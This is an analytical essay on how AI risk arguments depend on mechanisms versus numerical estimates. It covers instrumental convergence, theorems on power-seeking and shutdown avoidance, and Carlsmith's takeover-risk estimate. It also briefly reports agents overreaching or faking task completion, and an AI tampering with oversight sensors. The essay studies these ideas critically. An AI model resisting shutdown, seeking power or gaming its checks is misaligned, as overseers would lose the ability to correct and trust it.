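# When AI risk arguments can rest on a mechanism and when the numbers matter

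## What it means to argue from a mechanism or from a magnitude

Arguments about the risks of artificial intelligence take two forms. Some argue from a mechanism, describing the steps by which an AI system would end up hurting someone. Others argue from a magnitude, such as the harm's probability, its size or the year it will arrive. Most published arguments mix the two, so a reader who rejects one of the figures often can't tell how much of the argument still holds. Some recommendations would stay the same even if a figure were ten times too high, while an error of a fifth would be enough to reverse others.

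Nine cases follow: the philosophical argument that almost any goal gives an AI reason to seek power, Joseph Carlsmith's estimate of the risk from power-seeking AI, a dispute among forecasters over human extinction, the AI 2027 forecast, models of self-accelerating AI research, the threshold the developer Anthropic set for a twofold speed-up, an estimate of AI-assisted bioterrorism, the effect of AI-found software flaws on attackers and defenders, and safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough in a stated setting. The terms for comparing them predate AI and come mostly from statistics, biology and medicine.

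### The terms

A *mechanism* is a causal account of how one thing brings about another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) gives a minimal definition that many philosophers now share: a mechanism consists of parts that, through what they do and how they fit together, are responsible for some phenomenon. One of its examples is the greenhouse effect. Sunlight passes through the atmosphere, the Earth radiates infrared, and certain gases, including carbon dioxide, absorb infrared and trap heat. This is enough to tell us that more carbon dioxide raises the temperature. How many degrees it rises, and by when, are questions of *magnitude*, meaning how large, likely, fast or soon something is.

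Suppose a shop lets a chatbot answer its customers. The mechanism of loss is that the chatbot sometimes invents a refund rule, a customer believes it and returns goods after the real deadline, and the shop pays to avoid a quarrel. To estimate the magnitude, the manager multiplies five figures for the coming year: 20,000 chats a month, 10% of them about refunds, 2% of those answered wrongly, a quarter of the misled customers acting on the answer, and a cost of £80 for each one who does. The expected loss is £800 a month.

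Each of the five figures is an *input*, or parameter, whether somebody measured or guessed it. The *model structure* is the set of equations and steps that connect the inputs to the result. Here it includes the decision to multiply and the assumption that each customer gets a separate answer with its own chance of error. A *threshold* is a value at which the conclusion or the required action changes. Suppose an employee who catches every wrong refund answer would cost £3,000 a month. Hiring one saves money only if the expected monthly loss is above £3,000, so an estimate of £800 could be too low by a factor of 3.75 before the decision changes.

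### What an argument may conclude

The weakest conclusion the manager could draw is that the harm is *possible*. That conclusion requires that every step of the mechanism can happen, but it doesn't depend on whether the error rate is 2% or 0.02%. If a step is missing, for instance because the chatbot can only paste in the official refund policy, the argument fails. Philosophers call a description of how parts might produce a phenomenon a "how-possibly" account, and a description of how they in fact do, closely enough for the purpose, a "how-actually-enough" account. A coherent story is a how-possibly account until somebody has checked the steps.

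*Direction* is a stronger conclusion. Saying that the chatbot raises the shop's refund costs implies that it doesn't lower them by more through some other route, such as reminding customers of a deadline they would otherwise have argued about. If no effect lowers the costs, the direction holds even when the inputs are wildly wrong, but otherwise it depends on the sizes of the opposing effects.

A *ratio* stays the same when an error multiplies both sides equally. Suppose a newer chatbot gets 1% of refund questions wrong. Then the old one costs the shop twice as much, whether there are 20,000 chats or 200,000, because the number of chats multiplies both costs and cancels. An error on only one side doesn't cancel. If the newer chatbot was tested on easier questions, its measured error rate will be too low, and the ratio will be off by the same factor.

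The further the estimated loss is from a *threshold*, the larger the error can be without changing whether the loss crosses it, as with the factor of 3.75 above. An estimate of *absolute size* has no such margin, because when a model multiplies its inputs, a tenfold error in any one of them produces a tenfold error in the answer.

A *date* behaves differently again. Suppose the shop's monthly loss doubles every six months. The time until it reaches the threshold is then

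wait = doubling time × log₂(threshold ÷ starting value)

which for £800 and £3,000 comes to 1.9 doublings, or about 11 months. If the true starting loss is £400, the wait grows by one doubling, six months. If the true doubling time is a year, the whole wait doubles to 23 months. So under steady exponential growth a wrong starting point shifts the date by a fixed amount, while a wrong growth rate multiplies the wait. (That the growth is steady is itself part of the structure, and no less open to doubt than the rest.)

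### Two toy calculations

Many risk arguments rely, often implicitly, on the rule that prevention is justified if the probability of a loss times its size exceeds the cost of preventing it. If the probability is 5% and the loss is 1,000 units, the expected loss is 50 units. If prevention costs 1 unit, the break-even probability is 1 ÷ 1,000, or 0.1%, so prevention would still be justified even if the 5% estimate were almost fifty times too high. If prevention costs 40 units, the break-even probability is 4%, so lowering the estimate from 5% to 4% removes the case for acting. It is hard to see how anyone could tell 4% from 5% for an event that has never happened.

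When the precaution costs only 1, a supporter doesn't need to defend the 5%. The supporter can ask a sceptic for the lowest probability the sceptic finds plausible, and if the answer is 0.5%, the rule still recommends acting. In a *bounding argument* like this, the conclusion holds even if every doubtful input takes its least favourable plausible value. Lowering the probability alone isn't enough if the loss is also in doubt. If both are ten times too high, the true expected loss is 0.5, and even a precaution that costs 1 isn't worth it.

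The rule also assumes that prevention does no harm of its own. If a measure has a good effect of 10 and a bad effect of 9, the net effect is a gain of 1. That gain becomes a loss if the good effect is more than 10% smaller or the bad effect is more than about 11% larger. Both mechanisms can be real and experts can understand them well, but nobody can know whether the measure helps or harms overall without measuring quite precisely. If the bad effect were only 1, someone would have to overestimate the good effect tenfold before the sign changed.

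### Changing the inputs

*Sensitivity analysis* means changing a model's inputs to see how much the result changes. *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False* (Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues, 2017) uses the term more narrowly, for finding which inputs are responsible for the uncertainty in a prediction. It uses "uncertainty analysis" for finding how uncertain the prediction is, and notes that economists tend to call both "sensitivity analysis".

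The most common method is to change one input at a time. Suppose the shop's manager thinks the true value of each of the five figures could be half or double the estimate. Doubling any one of them raises the loss to £1,600, and halving it lowers the loss to £400. None of the eleven results, including the original, comes near £3,000, so the decision not to hire looks safe.

When all five inputs vary together, each taking three values, there are 243 combinations. The loss exceeds £3,000 in 51 of them (21%), and varying one input at a time misses all 51. Doubling any two inputs while the other three stay fixed is enough to exceed £3,000, since that gives a loss of £3,200.

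With more inputs, or with continuous ranges in place of three values, modellers cannot list every combination. Instead, they pick a random value for each input from its range, run the model, record the result, and repeat this thousands of times. This is called *Monte Carlo simulation*, and it produces a range of results and shows roughly how often each part of the range comes up. If the manager treated the three values as equally likely and the five inputs as independent, about a fifth of the runs would come out above the threshold.

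When a model's inputs are varied one at a time, the share of possible combinations left unexplored grows quickly with the number of inputs. Saltelli and colleagues picture all the combinations as a cube with one dimension per input. Moving one input at a time from the centre reaches only points within the largest sphere that fits inside the cube, so it never reaches the corners. The sphere fills about half of the cube with three inputs, but only about 0.25% with ten. Varying one input at a time is good enough if the model is linear, but of the 280 much-cited papers in their review, fewer than one in ten had a clearly linear model, and about a third used the method anyway.

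Varying all the inputs at once also has drawbacks. *8 quick tips for data-model integration in ecology* (2025) warns that a random draw may produce a combination of values that no real system could have. The analyst also has to choose a range for each input, and Saltelli and colleagues mention the temptation to "massage" these ranges when honest ones would give an embarrassingly wide range of results.

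### Why this leaves the structure untested

Suppose one of the shop's customers posts the invented refund rule on a forum, and two thousand people claim it in a week. None of the 243 combinations or Monte Carlo runs includes this event, because they all multiply the same five figures and treat each customer as independent. Running the model a million times would make its estimate more precise but would still leave this event out.

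Energy modellers distinguish between parametric, structural and unmodelled uncertainties. In an example from *Energy systems models are diagnostic tools, not projection machines* (2026), the rate at which a technology gets cheaper is a parametric uncertainty. The model's assumption of one central decision-maker with perfect foresight is structural. Political instability is unmodelled, because nothing in the model represents it.

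How much a model's structure matters varies, but Dumont, Alsaloum and colleagues (2025) measured it for one large model in *Uncertainty assessment of spatial dynamic microsimulations*. The model, MikroSim, simulates the life of each of Germany's inhabitants. The team ran it 518,000 times for the 36 districts of a single federal state and varied how it predicts who has a job. They changed the estimated coefficients, as Monte Carlo exercises usually do, and also the modelling choices: which statistical method to use, how many personal characteristics to include, and whether to adjust the results to regional data. By 2040, the error in the coefficients alone accounted for less than 1% of the variance in any outcome, while the number of characteristics accounted for up to 89% and the regional adjustment for up to 39%.

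Those figures slightly overstate the importance of model structure. The 89% comes largely from including a very crude version of the model, which Dumont and colleagues consider unlikely in real use. Without that version, the figure falls to 17%, and the figure for the adjustment rises to 56%. The coefficients also came from an unusually large survey, which keeps their errors small. Still, more runs or a bigger survey would not have reduced the effect of the modelling choices, and the team could measure that effect only for alternatives it had thought of and built.

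### Levins on robustness

In *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology*, the biologist Richard Levins (1966) argued that no manageable model could be general, realistic and precise all at once. A full description of the systems population biologists studied would have taken perhaps a hundred equations and hundreds of measurements, some of which he thought would need a lifetime each. Levins preferred to give up precision and use models that specify only that one quantity rises with another or exceeds it. Their predictions are also inequalities, such as that a quantity will be larger in one place than in another.

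But even a loose model contains artificial assumptions, and a result may come from one of those. So Levins would treat a problem with several models that share one biological assumption but simplify the problem in different ways. If the models agree, he calls the result a "robust theorem", meaning that it is largely free of the details of any one model. He wrote that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies". One of his examples is that species in an uncertain environment evolve to live in a broader range of conditions. He reaches broadly this result with three models. The first has two distinct kinds of environment, the second has a continuous range of environments, and the third tracks genetic change instead of arguing from what would be best for the population.

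The word "independent" carries most of the weight, and Levins gave a counter-example to show it. Take the claim that a species which can multiply faster will have a smaller average population. It follows from the standard equation for growth up to a limit,

dx/dt = rx(K − x)/K

where x is the population, r its maximum rate of growth and K the number the environment can support. It also follows from a quite different model, with many predators and prey and no K at all. That looks like robustness. In both models, though, a high r speeds up the crash when the population is too large as well as the recovery when it is too small. Nobody meant r to have that property, and real species may not have it. Add a term −px for animals that outside predators take, and the population settles at K(1 − p/r), which goes up with r. The result has reversed. Levins called the theorem "fragile".

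Agreement between models therefore supports a conclusion only when the models don't share the assumption in doubt. Ten estimates of the shop's losses that all treat customers as independent would agree about the forum post, and all would be wrong. Even when models are really different, how much their agreement is worth has been disputed since Orzack and Sober (1993) challenged Levins in *A Critical Assessment of Levins's The Strategy of Model Building*. A later reply, *Strategies of model building in population genetics*, defends robustness in that field as a tool for "if not confirmation, then something near enough". That seems about right, as long as someone has checked for a shared assumption.

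### A mechanism that worked while patients died

Leaving something out can ruin an argument even if it has no equations, and the standard example comes from medicine. After a heart attack, many patients have extra heartbeats, in which the left ventricle contracts before it has filled, and patients with many of them are more likely to die suddenly. Howick, Glasziou and Aronson (2013), in *Problems with using mechanisms to solve the problem of extrapolation*, set out the reasoning that led doctors to prescribe drugs to suppress these beats. The patient swallows the drug, the blood carries it to the heart, the drug changes the heart's electrical behaviour, the extra beats become rarer, and so fewer patients die. The early steps were well understood, and the drugs did make the extra beats rarer, but nobody knew whether this saved lives.

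The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST), begun in 1987, tested whether suppressing extra heartbeats with drugs would prevent deaths. Its investigators tried the drugs on 2,309 patients, then randomly assigned the 1,727 whose extra beats were suppressed to a drug or a placebo, so the mechanism had worked in everyone who entered the comparison. The trial's *Preliminary report* (1989) found that after an average of ten months, 56 of the 730 patients on encainide or flecainide had died (7.7%), compared with 22 of the 725 on placebo (3.0%). The rate of deaths from irregular heartbeats and cardiac arrests, which the drugs should have prevented, was 4.5% on the drugs and 1.2% on placebo. The investigators stopped the encainide and flecainide part of the trial. NEJM Journal Watch gave the final count as 63 deaths among 755 patients on the two drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo.

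If the last step of the reasoning had merely failed, both groups should have died at about the same rate. The excess deaths mean that the drugs also did harm in another way, and Howick and colleagues conclude that the drugs activated an unsuspected mechanism. This is like the earlier example of 10 and 9, except that the prescribers had counted only the 10. Because a randomised trial compares outcomes, it could show the sign of the net effect without anyone having to know the second mechanism. We can't run such a trial for a catastrophe that would happen at most once.

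It is debatable how unexpected the harm was. *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity* reports that safety data from 1980 and 1985 already linked flecainide to new rhythm disturbances, particularly in people with heart disease. Leefmann (2021), in *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?*, retells the philosopher Bennett Holman's reconstruction of the history, in which the experts had never agreed. Bernard Lown, a prominent supporter of the idea that extra beats bring on sudden death, had warned that only a minority of patients needed treatment. At a conference that the US drug regulator organised with the manufacturers, a chairman with industry backing steered the experts towards accepting fewer extra beats, rather than fewer deaths, as proof that a drug worked. On this account, CAST is less a lesson about careful reasoning from mechanisms than about companies that manufactured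 certainty, partly through marketing. This is a fair correction to the history, but it doesn't make the inference from fewer extra beats to fewer deaths any sounder.

CAST also doesn't show that mechanisms are useless for predicting direction. *Reinforced reasoning in medicine* distinguishes evidence for a mechanism from a story that people merely find compelling, and Howick and colleagues give cases where there was such evidence. In one, the anti-inflammatory drug benoxaprofen did well in trials on adults up to the age of 65, then killed a number of elderly patients. The liver breaks the drug down, and frail old people have weaker livers. From that one step, a doctor could have predicted that the risk would rise with age, though not how many people would die.

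## Instrumental convergence, an argument without figures

Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different goals would find many of the same means useful, such as staying in operation, gathering resources and keeping options open. The argument for it contains no figures that could be wrong, but its supporters and critics mostly disagree about words such as "most" and "likely", which stand in for figures that nobody has supplied.

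Omohundro (2008) argued in *The basic AI drives* that an AI system with a harmless goal can still do harm, because it will try to protect itself and acquire resources unless its designers take care. The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the idea in a 2012 paper and in the book *Superintelligence* (2014). For example, a machine whose only goal is to calculate digits of pi will calculate more of them with more computers, and none once somebody switches it off. It therefore has a reason to take the computers and to stop that person, even if it doesn't hate anyone or enjoy power.

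In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow quotes Bostrom's statement of the thesis and splits it into two claims. The first is that some things would raise an agent's chance of success "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations". The second is that many intelligent agents are therefore likely to pursue those things. Bostrom also held that intelligence can go with almost any goal, however strange. From this and the thesis he suggested, with some hedging, that an existential catastrophe (human extinction or something about as final) is the "default outcome" of building a machine far more intelligent than people, which is already a claim about likelihood.

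### What the power-seeking theorems prove

The argument stayed informal for years, and some researchers dismissed it as human ambition projected onto machines. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) gave it a mathematical form using a Markov decision process, a standard model in which an agent's actions affect which of a finite number of states it moves to next, and each state carries a reward. A policy is a rule for what to do in each state. An optimal policy collects the largest possible total reward, with later rewards usually counting for less.

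They define the power of a state as how well the agent could do from there, averaged over many possible sets of rewards:

power(s) = ((1 − γ) ÷ γ) × E[V*(s) − R(s)]

R(s) is the reward at state s, V*(s) is the highest discounted total reward the agent can get from s onwards, γ is the discount rate (between 0 and 1), and E is the average over possible rewards. If each reward is a random number between 0 and 1, a shutdown state that the agent can never leave has a power of 1/2. A state that lets the agent choose between two places to settle has a power of 2/3, because the larger of two such numbers averages 2/3.

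The main results compare all the ways of reassigning a set of rewards among the states. Suppose the options open after one action contain a copy of the options open after another, with the states relabelled. Then, under some conditions on which states the agent can reach, at least as many reassignments favour the action with more options as favour the other. If the agent cares about its average reward over an unlimited future, most reassignments also make it optimal to avoid ending up in any given inescapable state, and shutdown is usually such a state. In Pac-Man with the usual score removed, most ways of assigning rewards make it best to avoid being caught by a ghost immediately, because Pac-Man can't reach any other state after dying.

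How well the theorems describe real systems remains open. They cover optimal policies, and Turner and colleagues concede that even superhuman learned policies are rarely optimal. They conjecture, but don't prove, that agents with such policies would accumulate resources at the expense of others. The "most" in the theorems also counts every shuffle of the rewards equally. Turner and colleagues note that real systems are likelier to get some rewards than others, because designers usually try to specify good ones, though they add that this may be hard.

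### An agent with ten places to end up

Suppose an agent must either shut down or take a branch from which it can reach any of nine other end states. It cares only about the end state, and the value it places on each of the ten, including shutdown, is drawn independently from the same continuous distribution. Each is then equally likely to be its favourite, so the best choice avoids shutdown nine times in ten. With n other end states, the share is n ÷ (n + 1), whatever the shape of the distribution.

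Developers don't draw goals out of a hat, however. Suppose training makes every goal that ranks shutdown first k times as likely, relative to the other goals, as it would be in an even draw. Then

chance of avoiding shutdown = n ÷ (n + k)

With nine other end states, the chance falls from 90% to 50% when k is 9, and to 0.9% when k is 1,000. The theorem still holds because most possible goals still favour avoiding shutdown, even though training has made those goals less likely to arise.

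Training might instead either succeed completely or fail. With probability w, it gives the agent a goal that ranks shutdown first. Otherwise, every end state is equally likely to rank first. The chance of avoiding shutdown is then (1 − w) × n ÷ (n + 1), where n is the number of end states other than shutdown. The two models can give the same answer when n is nine, but they diverge as n grows.

| Other end states | Even draw | Shutdown-first goals 1,000 times likelier | Training succeeds 99% of the time |
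|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 90% | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| 1,000 | 99.9% | 50% | 1.0% |
| 1,000,000 | over 99.9% | 99.9% | 1.0% |

So it matters a lot whether each additional possible outcome is also another way for training to go wrong. Thorstad (2026) argues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that it isn't. He imagines choosing between helping an old lady across the street and robbing her. If blackmailing and murdering her are added as options, most ways of reassigning his values among the outcomes would favour a crime, but he is hardly more likely to commit one. This is persuasive for a person with a decent upbringing, but whether training gives an AI anything as dependable is an empirical question that can't be settled by counting goals.

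Thorstad also shows that the same counting can easily support the opposite conclusion. In this example, the shutdown state is replaced with Dreamland, a large closed network of states that the agent can never leave and where it only counts sheep. If Dreamland has 90 states and the branch outside still has nine, an even draw sends the agent to Dreamland ten times in eleven. Anyone who trusts the counting should then conclude that adding sheep-counting states can make a dangerous agent harmless. The sensible reply is that an intelligent agent would see all these states as much the same. But then the number of states doesn't predict what the agent does, including whether it avoids shutdown. This seems a good objection to the counting, though it doesn't affect the simpler argument that a machine can't do its job while it is switched off.

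### What an agent would give up for power

Being a billionaire would help Gallow pursue his ends, but he isn't likely to try to become one, because the money isn't worth the time it would take. Similarly, power may be useful to an agent without being rational to pursue. Whether pursuing it is rational depends on the time and resources the attempt would take, how likely it is to fail and what else the agent could do.

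The ten-state example can show how much the cost matters. Let the values be spread evenly between 0 and 1, and suppose that avoiding shutdown costs the agent a fixed amount c, because resisting takes effort or might go wrong. The chance that avoiding shutdown is still the best choice is

(1 − c) − (1 − c¹⁰) ÷ 10

The figure is 90% when resisting carries no penalty, 40% when the penalty is 0.5 and 11% when it is 0.8. The last two figures also depend on the even spread of values, unlike the 90%.

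The agent must also control what happens after it enters the branch. If chance picked among the nine end states, the agent would be comparing one random value with the average of nine others, and with evenly spread values it would enter only half the time. Gallow shows more generally that, in a one-off decision, an agent with randomly drawn desires is equally likely to prefer either of two acts. But he finds three weak biases: towards acts that leave less to chance, towards preserving one's desires, and towards acts that allow more choices later.

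The bias towards more choices produces the nine in ten, but it isn't a bias towards survival. Gallow describes a game in which the agent can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and, if it survives, choose again. All else equal, an agent with random desires is much more likely to play, because only playing can lead to more choices. Gallow considers preserving one's desires the most plausible item on Bostrom's list, but Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals.

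An agent can also want some power without wanting enough to remove humanity from control permanently. Thorstad points out that most people like being paid, few would rob a bank and hardly any want to rule the world. He argues that two of the six premises in Carlsmith's estimate of the risk from power-seeking AI rely on AI wanting power to the most extreme of these degrees. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne similarly argue that nation-states can seek power without obliterating every competitor, since they may care at least modestly about people elsewhere.

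One version of the thesis needs no counting, though. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, compares the positions an agent could be in by what it could bring about from each. If one position offers everything another does and more, an agent that maximises expected value never has a reason to prefer the narrower position, whatever its goals, and some goals give it a reason to prefer the wider one. If the wider position extends the possibilities in every direction, any agent that cares at all about how things turn out will prefer it and will take at least a small risk to get it.

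In the ten-state example, this amounts to letting the agent enter the branch and still shut itself down later. Entering then rules out no end state, so if it carries no penalty and only the end state matters, no amount of training towards shutdown can make entering a mistake. An agent trained to value obeying the order, however, would lose something by waiting.

Tarsney accepts that real choices are rarely so simple. Most actions close off some possibilities, so we often can't say which option gives more power without knowing what the agent wants. He thinks the result predicts more about agents with a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power. That makes sense, because an agent that could bring about almost anything has given up very little to get there. *The Veto Variable* (2026), partly a reply to Gallow, also derives the direction of an incentive without assuming how goals are distributed.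 It rightly concedes that "direction without magnitude yields an incentive, not a prediction", and this applies to Tarsney's results too.

### How goal-directed, how far off, how capable

In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) examines the wider argument for existential risk ("x-risk") and repeatedly encounters quantities that nobody has measured.

One is how goal-directed AI systems will be. A thermostat pushes a room towards 68 degrees, but a system that did everything possible to reach that temperature might rebuild the house, buy research and found a mining empire. Grace expects buyers to want much less goal-directedness than this, because a system that pursues its instructions too zealously becomes a nuisance long before it becomes dangerous. In one future she sketched, buyers mostly want systems that turn an input into an output without trying to bring anything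 about. That future now looks unlikely, since companies sell models as agents that work on a task for hours. Still, an agent that finishes a software project is far less goal-directed than a system that does everything possible to reach its goal.

The best answer to Grace here holds even if AI never becomes a perfect maximiser. If people ask for something humanity can't currently achieve, any system that reliably achieves it must find routes nobody has thought of. Some of those routes will involve taking resources or manipulating people.

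Grace also asks how far an AI's values would be from ours. People's values differ from one another, so some distance must be tolerable, and AI trained on photographs produces convincing faces without omitting obvious features, which suggests it could learn values as well. If the AI's valuation of every outcome is within ε of the true one, the outcome it picks is at most 2ε worse than the best available. But this holds only if the error is small everywhere. An AI might agree with us about every ordinary situation and be badly wrong about a rare one, such as one where it has tampered with the sensors that people use to check its work. A system that searches hard for high scores is likely to find the places where the scoring is wrong. The risk therefore depends on the largest error among the outcomes the system can reach, and a low average error isn't reassuring.

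Capability raises the same kind of problem. Grace observes that the Manhattan Project took a hundred thousand people several years, even with the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann among them. An AI somewhat cleverer than any one person isn't necessarily a match for everyone combined. Grace admits that taking over the universe would help with her own goals, including romance, but it would take far too much effort to consider. It may take an AI less effort, but it's unclear whether the difference is enough to turn a laughable plan into the obvious best one.

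If developers keep building more capable systems, the weakness of an early one may only postpone the problem. But the capability needed for a takeover also rises as people learn to control AI and use some systems to watch others. It's hard to see how anyone could tell whether AI capability will rise faster than the level needed for a takeover without measuring both.

Grace's neatest objection applies the whole argument to corporations instead of AI. Corporations pursue goals that don't match humanity's, seek power, and can do things no individual can, yet they haven't destroyed us. Anyone who replies that corporations aren't coherent or capable enough must then say how coherent and capable an AI would have to be. Grace still calls existential risk from AI a reasonable concern, but she doesn't see how anyone could think it overwhelmingly likely.

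### *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in 2023, in a passage Gallow quotes, that if anyone builds superhuman AI in anything like current circumstances, the most likely result is that "literally everyone on Earth will die". His book with Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), argues for this from mechanisms and doesn't rest the case on a probability. According to the book, developers grow an AI through training instead of designing it piece by piece, so they can't choose the preferences it ends up with. The book compares this to evolution, which shaped people to seek food for its energy, yet people went on to invent sweeteners that have almost none. It argues that a superintelligence whose preferences were that far from its makers' intentions would use the Earth for its own purposes, and that people would be unable to stop it.

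Yudkowsky and Soares compare their forecast to predicting that an ice cube will melt in hot water, even though nobody can say where each molecule will go. They are right that an outcome can be predictable when the path isn't. But we know the ice cube will melt because we know roughly how much heat the water holds and how much ice there is. A cup of hot water poured over an iceberg melts ice by the same mechanism, but it doesn't hold enough heat to melt the whole iceberg.

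The philosopher William MacAskill objected in a review that the book conflates misalignment with catastrophic misalignment and relies on a sudden jump in AI progress. Both objections concern magnitude. A defender could answer that a superintelligence would pursue its preferences so far that even a slight mismatch would leave nothing people value. That may be true, but it depends on how fast the damage grows with capability, and we can't learn that from the analogy with evolution.

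### The pressure in deployed models

AI agents already in use provide some evidence. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates advanced AI models, reported in its *Progress Report* (2026) that it knew of no agents taking egregious actions to gain long-term power outside artificial scenarios. However, agents facing hard tasks routinely overreached to finish them or to appear to have finished them.

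This is what we'd expect if training had made the pressure towards long-term power weak. We'd also expect it if the pressure depended on how long a task lasts, since an agent whose job ends tonight has little use for power next year. Only the second explanation gives us reason to expect stronger pressure in agents that work towards one goal for months, and we can't tell which explanation is right by observing short tasks.

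A developer deciding whether to test a new model for resistance to shutdown doesn't need to know which explanation is right. The mechanism gives a reason to expect that any agent pursuing goals will be under some pressure to gain resources, keep operating and keep its options open, and the test takes little effort compared with what it might reveal. That case for testing would hold even if the nine in ten were really one in a hundred. But deciding whether to release the model, or concluding that extinction is likely, requires knowing how strong the pressure is compared with what training has instilled, what the model would lose by resisting and how reliably people could stop it.

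## Carlsmith's six-step estimate of the risk from power-seeking AI

Instrumental convergence gives AI systems a reason to seek power, but it doesn't establish how often they would act on that reason or how often they would succeed. Carlsmith (2021) tried to estimate both in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report for the funder Open Philanthropy. The report splits one route to existential catastrophe by 2070 into six premises. Carlsmith estimates the probability of each premise assuming the earlier ones are true, so multiplying the six probabilities gives the probability that all the premises are true.

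The premises concern what Carlsmith calls APS systems, short for advanced, planning and strategically aware. These systems outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, hacking or persuasion. They also make and carry out plans, and they model with reasonable accuracy what more power over people would do for them.

| Premise | Original figure | Ten points higher | Ten points lower |
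|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Building APS systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 75% | 55% |
| 2. People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% | 70% |
| 3. Systems that wouldn't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 50% | 30% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in ways that do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 75% | 55% |
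| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 50% | 30% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 100% | 85% |
| All six | 5.1% | 12.7% | 1.6% |

In May 2022, Carlsmith added a note that his estimate had risen from about 5% to above 10%, without saying which premises had changed. Adding only seven points to the probability of every premise, with the last capped at 100%, gives almost exactly 10%. Raising every probability by ten points gives an estimate nearly eight times as high as lowering every one by ten, yet few people could explain why they would give something like premise 5 a probability of 40% rather than 50%.

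Changing one premise at a time leaves out most of that range. Premises 3 and 5, both at 40%, have the largest effect. Raising either by ten points moves the result to 6.4%, and lowering it by ten moves it to 3.9%. Ten points is a quarter of 40% but an eighth of 80%, so an error of a given number of points changes the result most in the steps Carlsmith thinks least likely.

Those two steps also depend heavily on how people would respond. For premise 3, Carlsmith expects ordinary testing to expose many power-seeking systems, unless the systems hide their motives, and expects developers to have good reasons not to release them. For premise 5, he points out that $1 trillion is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, and that this is far short of the end of human control. Damage on that scale might lead to product recalls, new laws or international bans. But a system could behave well long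 after its release because open power-seeking isn't yet worth the risk, and careful developers may lose out to reckless ones. A reader can accept all of these mechanisms without knowing whether 40% is right.

Carlsmith's central estimate varied between about 1% and 10% "depending on my mood". Open Philanthropy also asked other researchers to review the report and give their own estimates, which differed widely and had a median of about 9%. Anyone who now treats the first two premises as certain and keeps Carlsmith's probabilities for the other four gets 9.9%.

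### Whether six steps are too many

Carlsmith shared the report in a forum post, *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* (2021), and Rob Bensinger objected there that an estimate of 5% meant being 95% confident that no such catastrophe would happen by 2070. Bensinger thought the world looked like one where it would happen, barring surprises. He suspected that the estimate was an example of what Eliezer Yudkowsky calls the *multiple-stage fallacy*, in which splitting a claim into many steps makes it look less likely than it is.

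One reason this can happen is that people dislike giving very high probabilities. Someone who never goes above 90% on any step can't reach a combined probability above 73% with three steps, 53% with six or 28% with twelve, whatever the subject.

People may also fail to imagine that the earlier steps have happened. If AI systems had already done a trillion dollars of damage, despite years of warnings and strong commercial reasons to prevent it, that would be strong evidence that humanity is bad at controlling them. A forecaster who still pictures today's world will therefore give premise 5 too low a probability.

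Finally, the catastrophe could happen even if a premise is false. For instance, a system might gain power quietly and legally without first doing a trillion dollars of damage. Carlsmith therefore calls the estimate a lower bound and suggests adding a percentage point or two.

Carlsmith had anticipated the objection, and the report's appendix includes a version with three premises. They are that APS systems become feasible (65%), that safe ones are much harder to build than dangerous ones that look attractive (35%), and that the dangerous ones disempower humanity catastrophically (20%). The product is again about 5%. The agreement isn't much of a check, though, because Carlsmith tried to keep the figures in the two versions consistent.

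Carlsmith's better reply came in the forum discussion, where he asked critics to name the scenarios that the premises miss and say how likely they are. The ones he could think of, such as people building APS systems out of curiosity, made up no more than about half the risk. The total would be about 10% if the missing scenarios made up half the risk, and about 15% if they made up two-thirds. He also argued that a single overall forecast can hide how many things have to happen. Another commenter added that good forecasters often break questions into steps because people tend to overestimate the chance of dramatic events.

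That seems a fair defence of splitting the claim, but it doesn't settle which claim to split. Nate Soares, among others, prefers to ask what would have to go right for humanity to survive. Suppose six things must go right, and the person who dislikes high probabilities gives each of them 90%. The risk of catastrophe is then 47%. Reluctance to give high probabilities therefore lowers the estimate for whichever outcome the modeller has written as a chain, whether catastrophe or survival.

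### Replacing each figure with a range

Carlsmith's calculation uses a single figure for each premise. A health economist who writes as Froolow argued in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* (2022) that this hides how low the risk probably is. Froolow surveyed 42 people interested in AI risk, 14 of whom described themselves as experts. The questions were close to Carlsmith's, but they were conditional on someone inventing artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI as capable as people across the board), and they excluded catastrophes that someone deliberately ordered an AI to cause. Multiplying the average answers to the six questions gives 18.7%.

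Froolow then ran a Monte Carlo simulation, using a method that Sandberg, Drexler and Ord had devised to explain why we see no aliens. Each run used one person's answer to each of the six questions, drawn at random separately for each question, and multiplied the six answers together. After 5,000 runs, about 51% of the results were below 3%, and around one in twenty was 50% or higher. Froolow summarised the results with a headline figure of 1.6%, and concluded that we more likely than not live in a world where the risk is under 3%.

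Many results are low because one low answer lowers the product by more than a high answer can make up for. Four answers of 60% and one of 10% multiply to 1.3%, and even a sixth answer of 100% would not raise that.

### The mean and the median of a product

Suppose a catastrophe needs two steps, and the true probability of each is independently equally likely to be 10% or 90%. That makes four equally likely cases, with risks of 1%, 9%, 9% and 81%. The median risk is 9%, but the mean is 25%. An insurer who covered 400 separate such projects and planned around the median would expect 36 disasters and get about 100.

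The earlier rule for when prevention is worthwhile therefore has to use the mean. Most of the expected loss comes from the case where the risk is 81%, and the median doesn't reflect how bad that case is.

Nor does the mean fall just because we become less certain. For two uncertain probabilities x and y,

E[xy] = E[x] × E[y] + cov(x, y)

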